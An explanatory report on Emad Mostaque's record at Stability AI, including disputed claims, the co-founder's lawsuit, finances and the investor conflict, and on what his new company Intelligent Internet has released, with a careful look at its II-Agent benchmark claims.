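# Intelligent Internet's credibility and Emad Mostaque's record at Stability AI

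## Emad Mostaque, Stability AI and Intelligent Internet

Intelligent Internet (II) releases open artificial intelligence (AI) tools and plans a worldwide AI network based on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that no single one controls it. Emad Mostaque, a British former hedge-fund manager, started the company in 2024 after resigning as chief executive of Stability AI. Stability AI, based in London, funded and released Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model that anyone could download and run.

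Mostaque makes large claims for Intelligent Internet, including its software's test scores and a future currency that people would earn by doing useful computing. Other people disputed many of his earlier claims, so anyone who might use the tools or one day buy the currency has to decide how much to trust the new ones. Forbes reported in June 2023 that Mostaque had a history of exaggeration, which he disputed. He left Stability AI after a long conflict with two of its main investors.

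### From hedge funds to Intelligent Internet

Mostaque, born in Jordan in 1983, studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford and went into finance. According to his author biography on ElevenReader, an audiobook service, he was a hedge-fund manager for 13 years. In 2019 he started Symmitree, which aimed to make technology cheaper for poor people and lasted about a year. In 2020 he and Cyrus Hodes, later known as his co-founder at Stability AI, led a project to gather Covid-19 data for governments.

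Stability AI was incorporated on 4 November 2019, as recorded in Companies House's *Company Overview for STABILITY AI LTD*, its entry in the official British register. Some sources say the company began in 2019, and others say late 2020. The later date may refer to the start of its AI work, though that is a guess.

Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. In October, Stability AI announced it had raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. Mostaque had pitched the company as an "open" alternative to the privately held models of firms such as OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) credited that pitch with winning over both investors.

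Mostaque resigned as Stability AI's chief executive and left its board on 23 March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that day that his resignation followed quarrels with investors and waves of departures among senior staff. Mostaque wrote on X that the decision was his own and that he would now address the concentration of power in AI. Executives Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte took over as interim co-chief executives.

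Three weeks later, on 14 April 2024, a company named L42 Ltd was registered in Britain, according to CorpSignals' *L42 Ltd*, a commercial copy of the register's data. That entry does not mention Intelligent Internet, but two secondary sources link the two. Own Your Mind's *Intelligent Internet*, a review on a site that rates decentralised-AI projects, gives the same company number and lists Mostaque as sole director. IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet*, an online encyclopaedia entry, describes L42 as the parent company. If they are right, Intelligent Internet's legal entity dates from that spring.

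The name Intelligent Internet seems to have come later. For part of 2024, Mostaque presented himself as head of Schelling AI. South Africa Today's *Unleashing the power of decentralised AI* billed him as its chief executive at a summit that year, and The Sequence, an AI newsletter, interviewed him about it as his "new project". In the interview he mentioned Gemma 27B, which Google released in late June 2024, so L42 already existed by then. By 25 December 2024, the date of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI* (2024), he was the founder of Intelligent Internet.

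Schelling AI was more likely an earlier name for Intelligent Internet, or an earlier stage of it, than a separate company, although IQ.wiki's *Emad Mostaque* treats it as a separate venture. The two projects have almost the same content. Mostaque's description of Schelling AI to The Sequence included open models for health and education, Bitcoin as a precedent for paying people to supply computing power, and "universal basic intelligence" for everyone. In the December podcast, he described the same fields and the same precedent for Intelligent Internet, but used the phrase "universal basic AI". Neither his interviews nor the encyclopaedia entries record a renaming. On this evidence, it would be unfair to count Schelling AI as a venture that he started and dropped.

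### Who made Stable Diffusion

Much of Mostaque's reputation rests on Stable Diffusion, which grew out of a university project called Latent Diffusion. Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann led the project at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, working with Patrick Esser and Dominik Lorenz under their doctoral supervisor, Björn Ommer. Stability AI supplied computing power for Stable Diffusion. After its release, Rombach, Blattmann, Esser and Lorenz joined the company and led work on later versions.

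Mostaque said on The Cognitive Revolution that Rombach's team trained the original model before joining Stability AI, and that the company deliberately kept at arm's length. He was discussing the picture agency Getty Images' copyright suit against Stability AI, so distance from the training was convenient for him, but his account matches what is known from the academic side on the main point.

Common descriptions of Stability AI make it unclear who invented the method behind Stable Diffusion. The Sequence calls it "the company behind Stable Diffusion", and the ElevenReader biography says Mostaque "introduced" the model. Both phrases are defensible, but a newcomer could take either to mean that he or his staff invented the method.

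Stable Diffusion is good evidence that Mostaque could spot promising research early and pay for it, but weaker evidence that a company under him, such as Intelligent Internet, can build something comparable from scratch. The people who built the model did not follow him to Intelligent Internet. Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz resigned from Stability AI in March 2024, and former Stability AI staff founded Black Forest Labs, another image-model company, that year. Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution that many of his former colleagues had joined him at Intelligent Internet, but he did not name them.

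### What Intelligent Internet is for

Intelligent Internet's *The Blog* describes the company's founding mission as tackling the concentration of power in AI, high barriers to entry, opacity and the danger that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. Mostaque set out a four-part plan in *Master Plan (open source, not so secret)* in July 2025. The company would create a digital currency and issue coins only for verified, useful AI work. The currency would pay for a personal AI for everyone. People and their AI agents would coordinate through a shared open system, and all of it would draw on a clean, auditable body of knowledge instead of text scraped from the internet. Mostaque is not trying to build the most powerful model, and he argued on The Cognitive Revolution that existing models were already good enough to change most people's lives. He said the neglected work lay in regulated fields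 such as medicine, schooling and government, where he thinks nobody should have to rely on a system they cannot inspect.

Three terms run through all of this, and each has a loose and a strict sense.

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are free to download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and the maker cannot take it back. The weights alone do not show what data the model was trained on. Mostaque made this complaint on The Cognitive Revolution about Qwen, a popular family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba: "No one's got any idea what's inside that." Mostaque's *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* sets a stricter standard, with code, weights and datasets all under open licences so that an outsider could rebuild the system. Intelligent Internet does not fully meet it yet. According to Own Your Mind,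 its medical models are versions of Qwen3 that the company fine-tuned, or trained further, for medical questions. Intelligent Internet has published training datasets of its own, but these do not include the data Alibaba used to train Qwen3, so its claims of openness may apply to only part of a model.

Sovereign AI is AI that a country, institution or person controls instead of renting it from a foreign or private provider. *Sovereign AI*, an article based on a conversation with John Dickerson, chief executive of the open-source company Mozilla.ai, applies the idea to nations, companies, communities and individuals. Interest in it extends beyond Mostaque. In *The State of Sovereign AI*, Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues (2025) found that control over data (72%) and national security (69%) were the main reasons for interest among the organisations they surveyed, and that open-source software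 was the leading approach (81%). Mostaque applies the term to both states and individuals, sometimes in the same document, but a government can gain independence from foreign suppliers by controlling its national AI while its citizens may gain very little.

*Decentralised AI* spreads the computing, the data and the decisions over many independent parties. Fortune (2024) described a plan by Prime Intellect, another startup in the field, to pool computing power from around the world so that contributors could train open models together and share in owning them. Mostaque is more sceptical about decentralised training than his slogans suggest. He told The Sequence that decentralised training of full models will always lag behind training in one large cluster, because scattered machines lose too much time communicating. He expects a few large players to train the base models and many smaller parties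 to adapt them and improve the data. He also said that he had moved away from "decentralised" towards "distributed" AI. The two differ because a company can distribute work across a thousand machines and still make every decision itself. Own Your Mind found that all decisions at Intelligent Internet still rested with Mostaque.

### Four kinds of claim

Some claims about Intelligent Internet and its founder concern the past and can be checked against documents, preferably ones kept by a third party. Stability AI's founding date is easy to check this way, but the size of the new company is harder. Mostaque said on The Cognitive Revolution in December 2024 that he had a team of about 26 people and had not yet done a proper funding round. CorpSignals lists fifteen employees for L42 Ltd, whose latest accounts run to 30 April 2025, and warns that its figures may be inaccurate. Own Your Mind cites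 an estimate of 18 and mentions a group of engineers in Vietnam. These lower figures don't show that Mostaque's number was wrong, since a British company's accounts may leave out contractors and staff abroad, and people may have left in the meantime. Register entries are a good source for dates and legal entities, but a weaker one for who does the work.

Mostaque's record shows why any partnership he claims needs confirmation from the partner. According to PetaPixel's *'So Many Things Don't Add Up'* (2023), a summary of the Forbes investigation, Forbes reported that he had listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners when pitching to investors. Three of the four told Forbes they had no record of a partnership with Stability AI, and UNESCO knew of nothing beyond an early Covid-19 data initiative. Mostaque replied that he had worked with these organisations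 on the Covid-19 project. Even by his account, then, the ties came from a project separate from the image-model company he was asking investors to fund.

The same check applies to Intelligent Internet, which reports that Mostaque and Peter Diamandis announced a policy system called SAGE at a conference of the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation. Diamandis is on the foundation's board. A joint announcement at the partner's own event is much better evidence than a name on a slide, but it doesn't show whether the foundation has signed a contract, paid money or used the system. Only the foundation can confirm those details.

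The founder's reputation should matter least for technical results, because anyone with the skill can run the software. Intelligent Internet reports that II-Agent, its program for carrying out multi-step tasks, scored 61.8% on Terminal Bench, a fixed set of command-line test tasks. Own Your Mind points out that the company produced its scores itself, but also that others can test the released software and models. II-Agent relies on a separate language model, and the hosted version offers models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so its score reflects the model used as well as Intelligent Internet's own code. A fair repeat of the test would have to use the same model and settings, and a fair comparison would give rival agents that model too.

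Nobody can verify the company's plans in advance, only check whether it delivers what it described by the date it gave, and it has made few commitments about the blockchain that can be checked this way. In the white paper, Mostaque specifies some details, such as a limit of 21 million coins, but openly leaves others undecided, including how much money the network's operators must put at risk and what they lose for cheating. He expects about 99% of the coins to be in circulation some twelve years after launch, but that schedule starts only when the network does. Own Your Mind found no timetable even for a test network. In December 2024, Mostaque spoke on The Cognitive Revolution of making the system distributed and decentralised "within a few years", so on the loosest reading he still has time. The company could be tested more firmly if it set a date for a smaller step, such as a public test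 network with operators it does not control.

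## Mostaque's record at Stability AI: disputed claims, finances and investors

### What Forbes alleged in 2023

Forbes published its investigation of Mostaque on 4 June 2023, after interviewing more than 30 people. Its reporters accused him of overstating his education, his company's partnerships and its role in Stable Diffusion. Mostaque denied the accusations in a blog post, "On Setting the Record Straight", and PetaPixel compared the two accounts point by point. In most cases he had a real connection to what he claimed, and the dispute is over how much he exaggerated it.

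Mostaque said he had a bachelor's and a master's degree from Oxford. Forbes reported that he had no master's degree but was applying for an "Oxford MA", which the university grants to its alumni without further coursework. Mostaque replied that he technically had neither degree because he had missed his graduation ceremony, and that he had paid £60 to receive both by post. By his own account, he had claimed both degrees before Oxford conferred them. Claiming the MA early is a minor matter to anyone who knows the custom, but an investor who didn't could easily have thought he had done postgraduate study.

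The Amazon claim mattered more to the business. Forbes alleged that Mostaque had talked up an ordinary purchase of computing power from Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), by claiming an 80% discount. A Stability AI spokesperson told Forbes there was no special deal. Three former employees said AWS had threatened to cut off access over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Mostaque said the companies had a "strategic business alliance", under which AWS built a dedicated cluster to Stability AI's requirements, and that they had resolved some "payment timing issues" by August.

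A former employee gave a somewhat later date in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), a Fortune article based on 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents. The employee said Stability AI cleared its backlog with AWS only when Coatue and Lightspeed invested. Their deal closed on 19 September 2022. Both sides therefore agree that the company paid late. The claimed discount looks unsupported, since Mostaque's own spokesperson contradicted it. The claim of a "strategic alliance" is too vague to prove or disprove.

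Mostaque had listed the OECD, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank as partners, but they had no record of a partnership, and he pointed to his Covid-19 project. PetaPixel found no mention of the partnerships in his blog post. According to Turing Post's *Stability AI Chronicle*, a newsletter profile, representatives of UNESCO, the WHO and the World Bank spoke at the project's online launch in July 2020, which is evidence of contact but does not establish a partnership.

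Forbes also reported that Mostaque's pitches to investors described Midjourney, a rival image generator, as part of a shared "ecosystem" with Stability AI. The pitches apparently also said that Stability AI had co-created Midjourney and organised its user community. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, said Mostaque had made a "very small" donation and nothing more. Mostaque answered that the two had discussed creating products together in the summer of 2022, before Stability AI decided to make its own, and that his pitches always listed Midjourney as independent. Even if all of that is true, discussing joint products would not make Stability AI a co-creator of Midjourney.

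The complaint about Stable Diffusion concerned credit. Björn Ommer, the professor who led the original research, told Forbes that Stability AI did not know of the work when his group created it and "jumped on this wagon only later on". According to Forbes, Mostaque put out press releases that left out the model's origins. He replied that the company had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator, alongside Ommer's group in Munich and the AI company Runway. In a statement to Congress dated 17 May 2023, before the Forbes article, Stability AI (2023) wrote that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release the model, although it did not name them in that sentence. This partly supports Mostaque's reply, since it shows that the company didn't always claim sole credit, but it doesn't address the complaint about the press releases.

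The evidence on these points varies in quality. Ommer and Holz spoke on the record about their own work, and Mostaque conceded part of the Oxford story, but the account of the AWS threat comes from former employees whom Forbes did not name. Some of his other stories cannot be checked. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that several people told Bloomberg he claimed to have been a secret agent for the British government. When Bloomberg asked him about his resignation, he joked that he had gone back to being one.

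### The co-founder's lawsuit

Cyrus Hodes sued Mostaque and Stability AI in a federal court in San Francisco on 13 July 2023. Daily Journal's *Man says he cofounded Stability AI, tricked into selling out for $100* (2023) reports that an earlier such suit had been withdrawn. In *Complaint*, Hodes (2023) alleged that Mostaque had tricked him into giving up 15% of the company for $100. He sold Mostaque 800,000 shares for $80 in October 2021 and the remaining 200,000 in May 2022, at the price he had originally paid.

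Hodes says he thought the shares were nearly worthless because the Covid-19 project had failed. The project was due in November 2020. In July 2021 The Future Society, a non-profit partner that Hodes had helped to found, ended its agreement with Stability AI over "repeated failure to deliver". Hodes quotes a message he sent Mostaque in June 2021 about finding an honourable way out with the project's backers, among whom he listed UNESCO and the WHO. The message reflects badly on Mostaque's management, but it suggests that Mostaque had not entirely invented his ties to those two organisations.

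According to Hodes, Mostaque blamed the delays only on outside forces while secretly working on an image generator. Three days before the first sale, Mostaque wrote to Hodes that he was turning the company fully towards climate work. Hodes points out that Mostaque had bought specialised AI processors that June, supposedly for climate models, and had posted an AI-generated landscape on Twitter in September. Neither fact proves much, because the processors could serve either purpose and the post did not mention Stability AI. Mostaque's later interviews are more damaging, because he said in them that he had begun moving towards an image generator around the end of 2020.

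Hodes also alleged that Mostaque was negotiating with venture capital firms at a $1 billion valuation when he bought Hodes's last shares in May 2022. This fits poorly with the Fortune account, in which Coatue first wrote to Mostaque in August 2022, about ten days after the image generator's first public test. In a later brief, Hodes instead cited internal forecasts that the company would be worth $100 million or more within weeks. Smaller investors valued the company at $100 million shortly before the Coatue deal, according to Mathews and Garfinkle. Hodes received $20 for the last 200,000 shares, about 3% of the company, which would have been worth around $3 million at that valuation, before dilution by new shares.

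*Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (Mollman, 2023) takes its figure of more than $500 million from the complaint. That figure needs more caution because it assumes a $4 billion valuation, and Stability AI never raised money at that valuation. At the $1 billion valuation it did reach, a 15% stake would have been worth $150 million before dilution.

Hodes also alleged that Mostaque had used company money to rent a London flat for his family and had admitted it when confronted. Metz and Bergen reported that Mostaque and the company disputed Hodes's allegations. The company called the suit "without merit". In October 2023 its lawyers asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Hodes had "a clear case of seller's remorse" (Konnath, 2023, *Stability AI CEO Says AI Expert Merely Has 'Seller's Remorse'*). Mealey's *Stability AI Defendants Say Remorse Over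 Share Sale Can't Form Basis* (2023) reports that they also objected to defending the case in California.

By 2024 the dispute was before the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. Lexis Legal News' *Cyrus Hodes v. Mohammad Amad Mostaque, et al* summarises the arguments on a new motion to dismiss. The defendants said that Hodes had asked to leave, had started the sale himself and could have investigated the company's plans, and that they had no duty to disclose those plans. Hodes replied that he had relied on "concrete lies" about them. Much of the case depends on whether he did. By his own account, Hodes already wanted to leave in July 2021, before the message about climate work, to protect his reputation, so a court might conclude that he would have sold anyway. Hodes says he would never have sold for $100 had he known the truth.

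Hodes filed that reply on 19 April 2024. The published record of the case seems to end there, with no sign of a ruling or settlement, so his claims remain allegations.

### How the money ran short

Forbes published a second investigation soon after Mostaque resigned, this time drawing on internal documents. In one of them, a financial forecast from October 2023, management expected $11 million of revenue for the year. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*, expected costs were $153 million, made up of $99 million for computing and $54 million for staff. That meant an expected loss of $142 million, with Stability AI on course to spend about $14 for every dollar it earned, including $9 on computing. Some later articles cite the $153 million without making clear whether it refers to costs or losses.

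Bergen and Metz (2023) reported in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* that the company was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll in October 2023, less than the annual forecast's monthly average of nearly $13 million. Some of the gap may be computing that Stability AI had used but not paid for. Revenue was low but growing. Mostaque wrote on X that the company had made $1.2 million in August and would make $3 million in November, then deleted the post. By February 2024, management was projecting $5.4 million in revenue and $8 million in costs for the month, according to The Decoder.

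That growth came late. By October 2023 the company had less than $4 million in cash, enough for about two weeks' spending. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, listed the unpaid bills that Forbes had found. Stability AI had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay its August bill on time. The August bill was $7 million, almost six times that month's revenue. The company also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another supplier of computing power. These amounts total $9.6 million, not including the AWS bills for September and October.

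Official filings, which don't depend on leaked documents or anyone's view of Mostaque, broadly support this account. Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, a commercial copy of the British companies register, implies that Stability ended 2023 with about £3.3 million in cash and £55.9 million in liabilities.

The chipmaker Intel agreed in October 2023 to invest just under $50 million through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Forbes later found that only $20 million had arrived. Two people told Bergen and Metz that the money depended partly on Stability AI using Intel's processors. Sources told Sifted, a news site about European startups, that the company had to spend most of the money on access to Intel's hardware, which would have made that portion unavailable for wages or old bills. A Stability AI spokesperson denied that the capital received so far came with any such condition.

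Stability AI's management planned to resell leased computing power in 2024 and told investors this would bring in $139 million, about 98% of expected revenue. Only about $3 million would come from the company's own models and everything else. Former employees told Forbes that the company described the service as "managed" when it wasn't managing anything. *Instability at Stability AI*, a newsletter article, reports that the company had also tried and failed to agree terms with Samsung, Snap, Canva and the government of Singapore. Data Center Dynamics noted that Stability AI never delivered the models it had promised to build for nations, an idea similar to what Mostaque now promotes as sovereign AI.

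Mostaque acknowledged on X that the company had begun to concentrate on revenue only in late 2023, that it had made mistakes in managing its team, and that he was "a bit of a weird CEO that folk didn't like". He also argued that critics were holding a two-year-old company to an unfair standard, since OpenAI had had seven years and more than a billion dollars to build its models. Heavy losses are normal at AI companies, and Stability AI's models were popular, but Mostaque committed the company to a $99 million computing budget without a backer the size of Microsoft, which backed OpenAI.

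### Coatue and Lightspeed

The investors' doubts began before the first Forbes article. By the end of January 2023, about four months after the investment closed, Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner on Stability AI's board, had told the company that it should hire a new chief executive, according to a person who spoke to Mathews and Garfinkle. Former employees told Fortune that the company had no structure and no clear strategy in its early days. Mostaque replied that a defined business strategy would have been "weird" at that stage. He also blamed a "clash of cultures" and admitted that he had picked some of the wrong leaders, who then lost their jobs.

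The investors wanted Mostaque to raise more money. A former employee said he promised potential backers a "data room" of confidential business documents in two weeks but never produced it. Mostaque said that existing and strategic investors got access when they asked, and that others did not because the company had never begun a formal fundraising process.

Relations worsened further after June 2023. Lightspeed told Stability AI's leaders that the company's cash position had surprised it and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard earlier. Mathews and Garfinkle saw documents recording this complaint, so it is one of the better-supported points in the conflict. It bears on trust more directly than the Oxford degree does, because the investors needed those figures to judge whether the company could survive. The published accounts do not establish whether the inconsistency came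 from poor bookkeeping or an attempt to mislead.

Gaurav Gupta of Lightspeed gave up his role as a board observer that autumn over what Bloomberg described as differences about the company's direction. Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October, but sources said this was because Intel was about to invest and Coatue owned a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. Coatue's departure alone is therefore weak evidence of an investor revolt.

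In a letter to management on 24 October 2023, Coatue called on Mostaque to step down and on the company to seek a buyer. It blamed his leadership for the loss of several senior managers and for the company's precarious finances. It also asked what Stability AI had paid Mostaque, his wife Zehra Qureshi, who had been an executive there, and two other executives, Peter O'Donoghue and Scott Trowbridge. Coatue wanted board members from outside management to approve any future bonuses.

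Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments. That approval is more reassuring if it came while Viswanath, who was a member until October, could have objected. After Coatue left, three of the four board members, Mostaque, O'Donoghue and Trowbridge, were people whose pay Coatue was asking about. The fourth was an outside investor, Jim O'Shaughnessy. No published evidence shows that any of the payments were improper.

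Stability AI approached possible buyers that autumn, including the AI companies Cohere and Jasper, according to people who spoke to Bergen and Metz. Cohere declined to talk. A Stability AI spokesperson said that several parties had shown interest but that the company was not trying to sell itself, and called Mostaque's leadership "instrumental".

Coatue could not force Mostaque out. He told Fortune that he held a majority of the votes and that no mechanism existed to remove him. Joseph Jacks, another investor in Stability AI, took his side and told Fortune that Coatue and Lightspeed were bad investors who had "tried to kick him out of his own company". As an investor, Jacks was no more neutral than the two funds. The funds also bear some responsibility for their disappointment. Coatue offered terms within ten days of its first email, although the investors then had more than a month to run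 a background check, speak to customers and examine the AWS contract. Clark raised the question of the investors' responsibility in a column for The Information, *Stability AI Drama Spotlights VC Accountability*.

Meanwhile, staff kept leaving. Sifted counted ten senior employees who left in 2023, along with Ed Newton-Rex, the head of audio, who objected to the company's approach to copyright. The company suffered a heavier loss in March 2024, when Stable Diffusion's main researchers resigned. Mostaque resigned the same month.

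Forbes reported that Mostaque left only after his backers united against him, while he presented leaving as his own choice. He told Fortune that he had been considering it for a month and that there were "better CEOs than me to scale a business". Both versions could be true. He held a majority of the votes and could probably have stayed, but he would have been running a company with little cash, hostile investors and few of the people who had built its reputation.

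### Stability AI after Mostaque

The company came close to failing. In the months after Mostaque left, it was again discussing a sale and owed cloud providers about $100 million, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell*, which relied on The Information. That is more than the £55.9 million of total liabilities in the British filing for the end of 2023. The debts may have grown after that date, or some may have belonged to a different company in the group.

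Stability AI survived under new management. Prem Akkaraju is now chief executive, and the film director James Cameron joined the board in September 2024. On 28 October 2024, Stability AI, Inc. replaced Mostaque as the British company's registered controlling owner. The change does not show whether he kept any shares in the group. Coatue was still an investor in 2025, according to Nicol-Schwarz's Sifted report that year on a partnership between Stability AI and the advertising group WPP.

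The company now earns money partly by restricting what it once gave away. In December 2023 it announced that businesses would have to pay a monthly subscription for its most advanced models. Mostaque was still in charge, so the move away from openness began before his successors took over.

The accounts for 2024, filed in December 2025, show that the company was growing but still had large liabilities. According to Endole, turnover was £43.9 million, or roughly $56 million, about five times the revenue management had forecast for 2023. Cash rose to £19.1 million and the number of employees rose from 45 to 59. Liabilities also rose, to £65.2 million, and exceeded the company's assets by £41.7 million. Some of the liabilities may be owed within the group, so they are not a reliable measure of debts to outsiders. The turnover figure does not separate revenue from AI models from revenue from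 other business, such as reselling computing power.

Stability AI was still operating in 2026 and still faced a copyright suit from Getty Images, which had accused it in 2023 of copying more than 12 million photographs to train its models. In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss most of Getty's claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether Stability AI broke the law.

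## What Intelligent Internet has released and what is still only planned

Intelligent Internet has released a working AI agent, medical and search models, and training datasets, all of which anyone can download. Own Your Mind reports that, as of its last check on 27 April 2026, the models and datasets were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. There was still no sign of the company's blockchain, its currency, or SAGE, a policy system it announced in October 2025.

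### The agent, the models and the datasets

II-Agent gives a language model a task and tools to carry it out, such as a web browser and a command line. Its code has been on the code-sharing site GitHub since 7 April 2025, according to the *II-Agent* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code. A hosted version opened to everyone in October 2025. Intelligent Internet later announced a first production version in *II-Agent V1 is Here* and promised to make it available to all "in a few weeks". Anyone repeating the company's tests would therefore need to check which version the public code contains.

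II-Medical answers medical questions and comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). II-Search looks up information and has 4 billion parameters. Intelligent Internet fine-tuned both families from Alibaba's Qwen3. The smaller medical model runs offline on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Own Your Mind's reviewer ran it and reported that it worked, but did not repeat the company's tests. The model is not meant for treating patients.

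The twenty datasets include 2.2 million worked medical examples and 342,000 reasoning problems. They may stay useful longer than the models because other developers can train newer models on them. The company also runs II-Commons, a research tool. Its hosted version has let users search medical and scientific papers since December 2025. By 19 May 2026, Intelligent Internet had announced Factory, a video-making tool, and Logos, a system it credits with new physics results, which physicists would have to judge.

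### Who deserves credit for a score

Other companies deserve part of the credit for II-Agent's scores because it runs on their models. In May 2025 it ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later hosted version offered Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Chat*.

Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggest how much the model and the agent each contribute to a score. The programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2026) analysed 27 entries in *Terminal Bench 2.0*. One agent, Terminus 2, scored from 35% to 65% depending on the model it ran. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored from 63% to 75% depending on the agent. The model mattered more, but a good agent could add more than ten points.

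Intelligent Internet's contribution is easier to estimate for II-Search. According to company figures quoted in Own Your Mind, II-Search-4B answered 91.8% of the factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark correctly, compared with 76.8% for the Qwen3 model it was built on. A model that small could hardly have memorized so many answers, so the Qwen3 model presumably had search tools too. If both models had the same tools, the 15-point gain comes from Intelligent Internet's own work.

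Credit for II-Medical is harder to divide between Intelligent Internet and Alibaba, which made the Qwen3 model it is based on. Intelligent Internet reports that the 8-billion-parameter II-Medical averaged 70.49% on ten medical benchmarks, about as well as models four to nine times its size. The original Qwen3 model's results on the same tests would show how much Intelligent Internet added. An updated version of II-Medical scored 46.8% on HealthBench, which grades answers in realistic health conversations against criteria written by doctors. That is close to the score of Google's MedGemma-27B, which is more than three times as large. If the result holds up, it matters most to clinics that want to keep data on their own machines. The result dates from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how II-Medical compares with the largest models of late 2026.

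In May 2025, the company made its first big claim, that II-Agent had beaten closed rivals on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that people find simple but that require browsing and other tools. Those rivals included Manus, an agent that had scored 65%. II-Agent was running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, so the result has little bearing on which agent is best now.

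### A lead of 3.8 points

Intelligent Internet's best-known figure is its 61.8% score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which it compares with 58.0% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced this version, describes 89 tasks, each with tests that check whether the agent succeeded. The 3.8-point gap is therefore about 3.4 tasks.

Most of the entries that simonw analysed had attempted each of the 89 tasks five times, for 445 attempts per entry. Out of 445 attempts, 61.8% is 275 successes and 58.0% is 258, a difference of 17. But an agent that solved 55 of the 89 tasks in a single pass would also score 61.8%. When it announced the result, the company did not state how many attempts it had made.

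The number of attempts matters because an agent's results vary between attempts. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench*, a partial copy of the ranking from 27 April 2026, lists margins of error of about three points either way for official entries with similar scores. If both scores had that margin, the margin on the difference between them would be about 4.2 points, slightly more than the claimed lead, and it would be wider if either score came from a single pass.

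The company did not name the model behind the score either. Gemini 3 Pro is the most likely of the three it offered at the time, because other agents scored between 62% and 69% with it, while none of the listed agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 47%. If II-Agent did use Gemini 3 Pro, some other agents soon scored higher with the same model.

II-Agent does not appear in Codesota's copy or among simonw's 27 entries, but it may still have been on the official leaderboard. Codesota shows only 39 of 124 rows and leaves out at least one entry with a score close to II-Agent's. The final leaderboard had 142 entries, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Until someone finds II-Agent among them, the score is best treated as the company's own claim.

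In May 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers released version 2.1 to fix faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some tasks depended on websites that had changed, some allowed too little time or computing power, and some had instructions that did not match the tests. Of the agents the maintainers retested, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved the most, by 12.1%. II-Agent's small lead over Claude Code might disappear if both agents were rerun on the corrected tasks.

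Either way, 61.8% is no longer a leading score. It was above the median of 44% on version 2.0, but the best entry reached 84.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 87.64% on the corrected version by 1 October 2026, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and newer versions of the benchmark use harder tasks. Users can connect their own models to II-Agent, so it might well do better today with a newer one. The announcement also does not identify the model used for the company's other coding score, 45.1% on SWE Bench Pro.

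### One outsider's test

Li (2025) tried II-Agent on two tasks in May 2025 for *Open-Source AI Agent II-Takes the Lead in Benchmark Wars*, an article on the technology site HackerNoon. The easy one was recreating the Nokia game Snake for a web browser. II-Agent succeeded at the first attempt and imitated the look of an old phone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the same instruction without II-Agent, produced a game that ended as soon as it started. This is only one example, but it compares the same model with and without the agent, which the company's headline scores do not.

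The harder job was a website about the history of Nokia phones, with pictures and facts for each model. It failed four times:

- On the first attempt, II-Agent researched every phone until one slow website timed out, and then it stopped.
- On the second, Li asked for only five phones. II-Agent ignored the limit and stopped when it reached Anthropic's cap on requests.
- On the third, Li asked for a mock-up first. II-Agent tried to run it on a network port that its own software was already using, and Li had no way to interrupt and correct it.
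- On the fourth, the mock-up worked, but the research hit Anthropic's cap again.

A day later Li tried again and got a finished site, which Li called 99% successful. II-Agent lost track of the files at launch, so Li started the site by hand.

Anthropic's cap caused two of the failures, and a user with a higher allowance might have avoided them. II-Agent itself could not recover from ordinary setbacks. Li thought this was true of AI agents in general. The test also covers an early version that the company has since replaced. Even so, II-Agent was not dependable on a job that a patient person could do, despite its high score on GAIA.

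### Signs of use

GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it, or "fork" it to make their own copy. II-Agent attracted most of its stars early:

| Date | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 2,405 | 351 |
| 25 March 2026 | 3,191 | 487 |
| 22 May 2026 | about 3,400 | 525 |

The June figures come from Ecosyste.ms, the March ones from a copy of Intelligent Internet's GitHub page, and the May ones from the *Intelligent-Internet/ii-agent* page on beam, a site that tracks AI software. About 70% of the stars arrived within nine weeks of the project's creation, which suggests a burst of interest around the launch and slower growth afterwards.

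Nine people had contributed code by May 2026, when the latest change was about a month old and beam rated the project "stalling". Own Your Mind counted five code updates in a year. That seems too few for a product with several releases, so the company may develop in private and publish its work in large batches. If so, the count is a poor measure of effort, but outsiders have little chance to follow the work or contribute.

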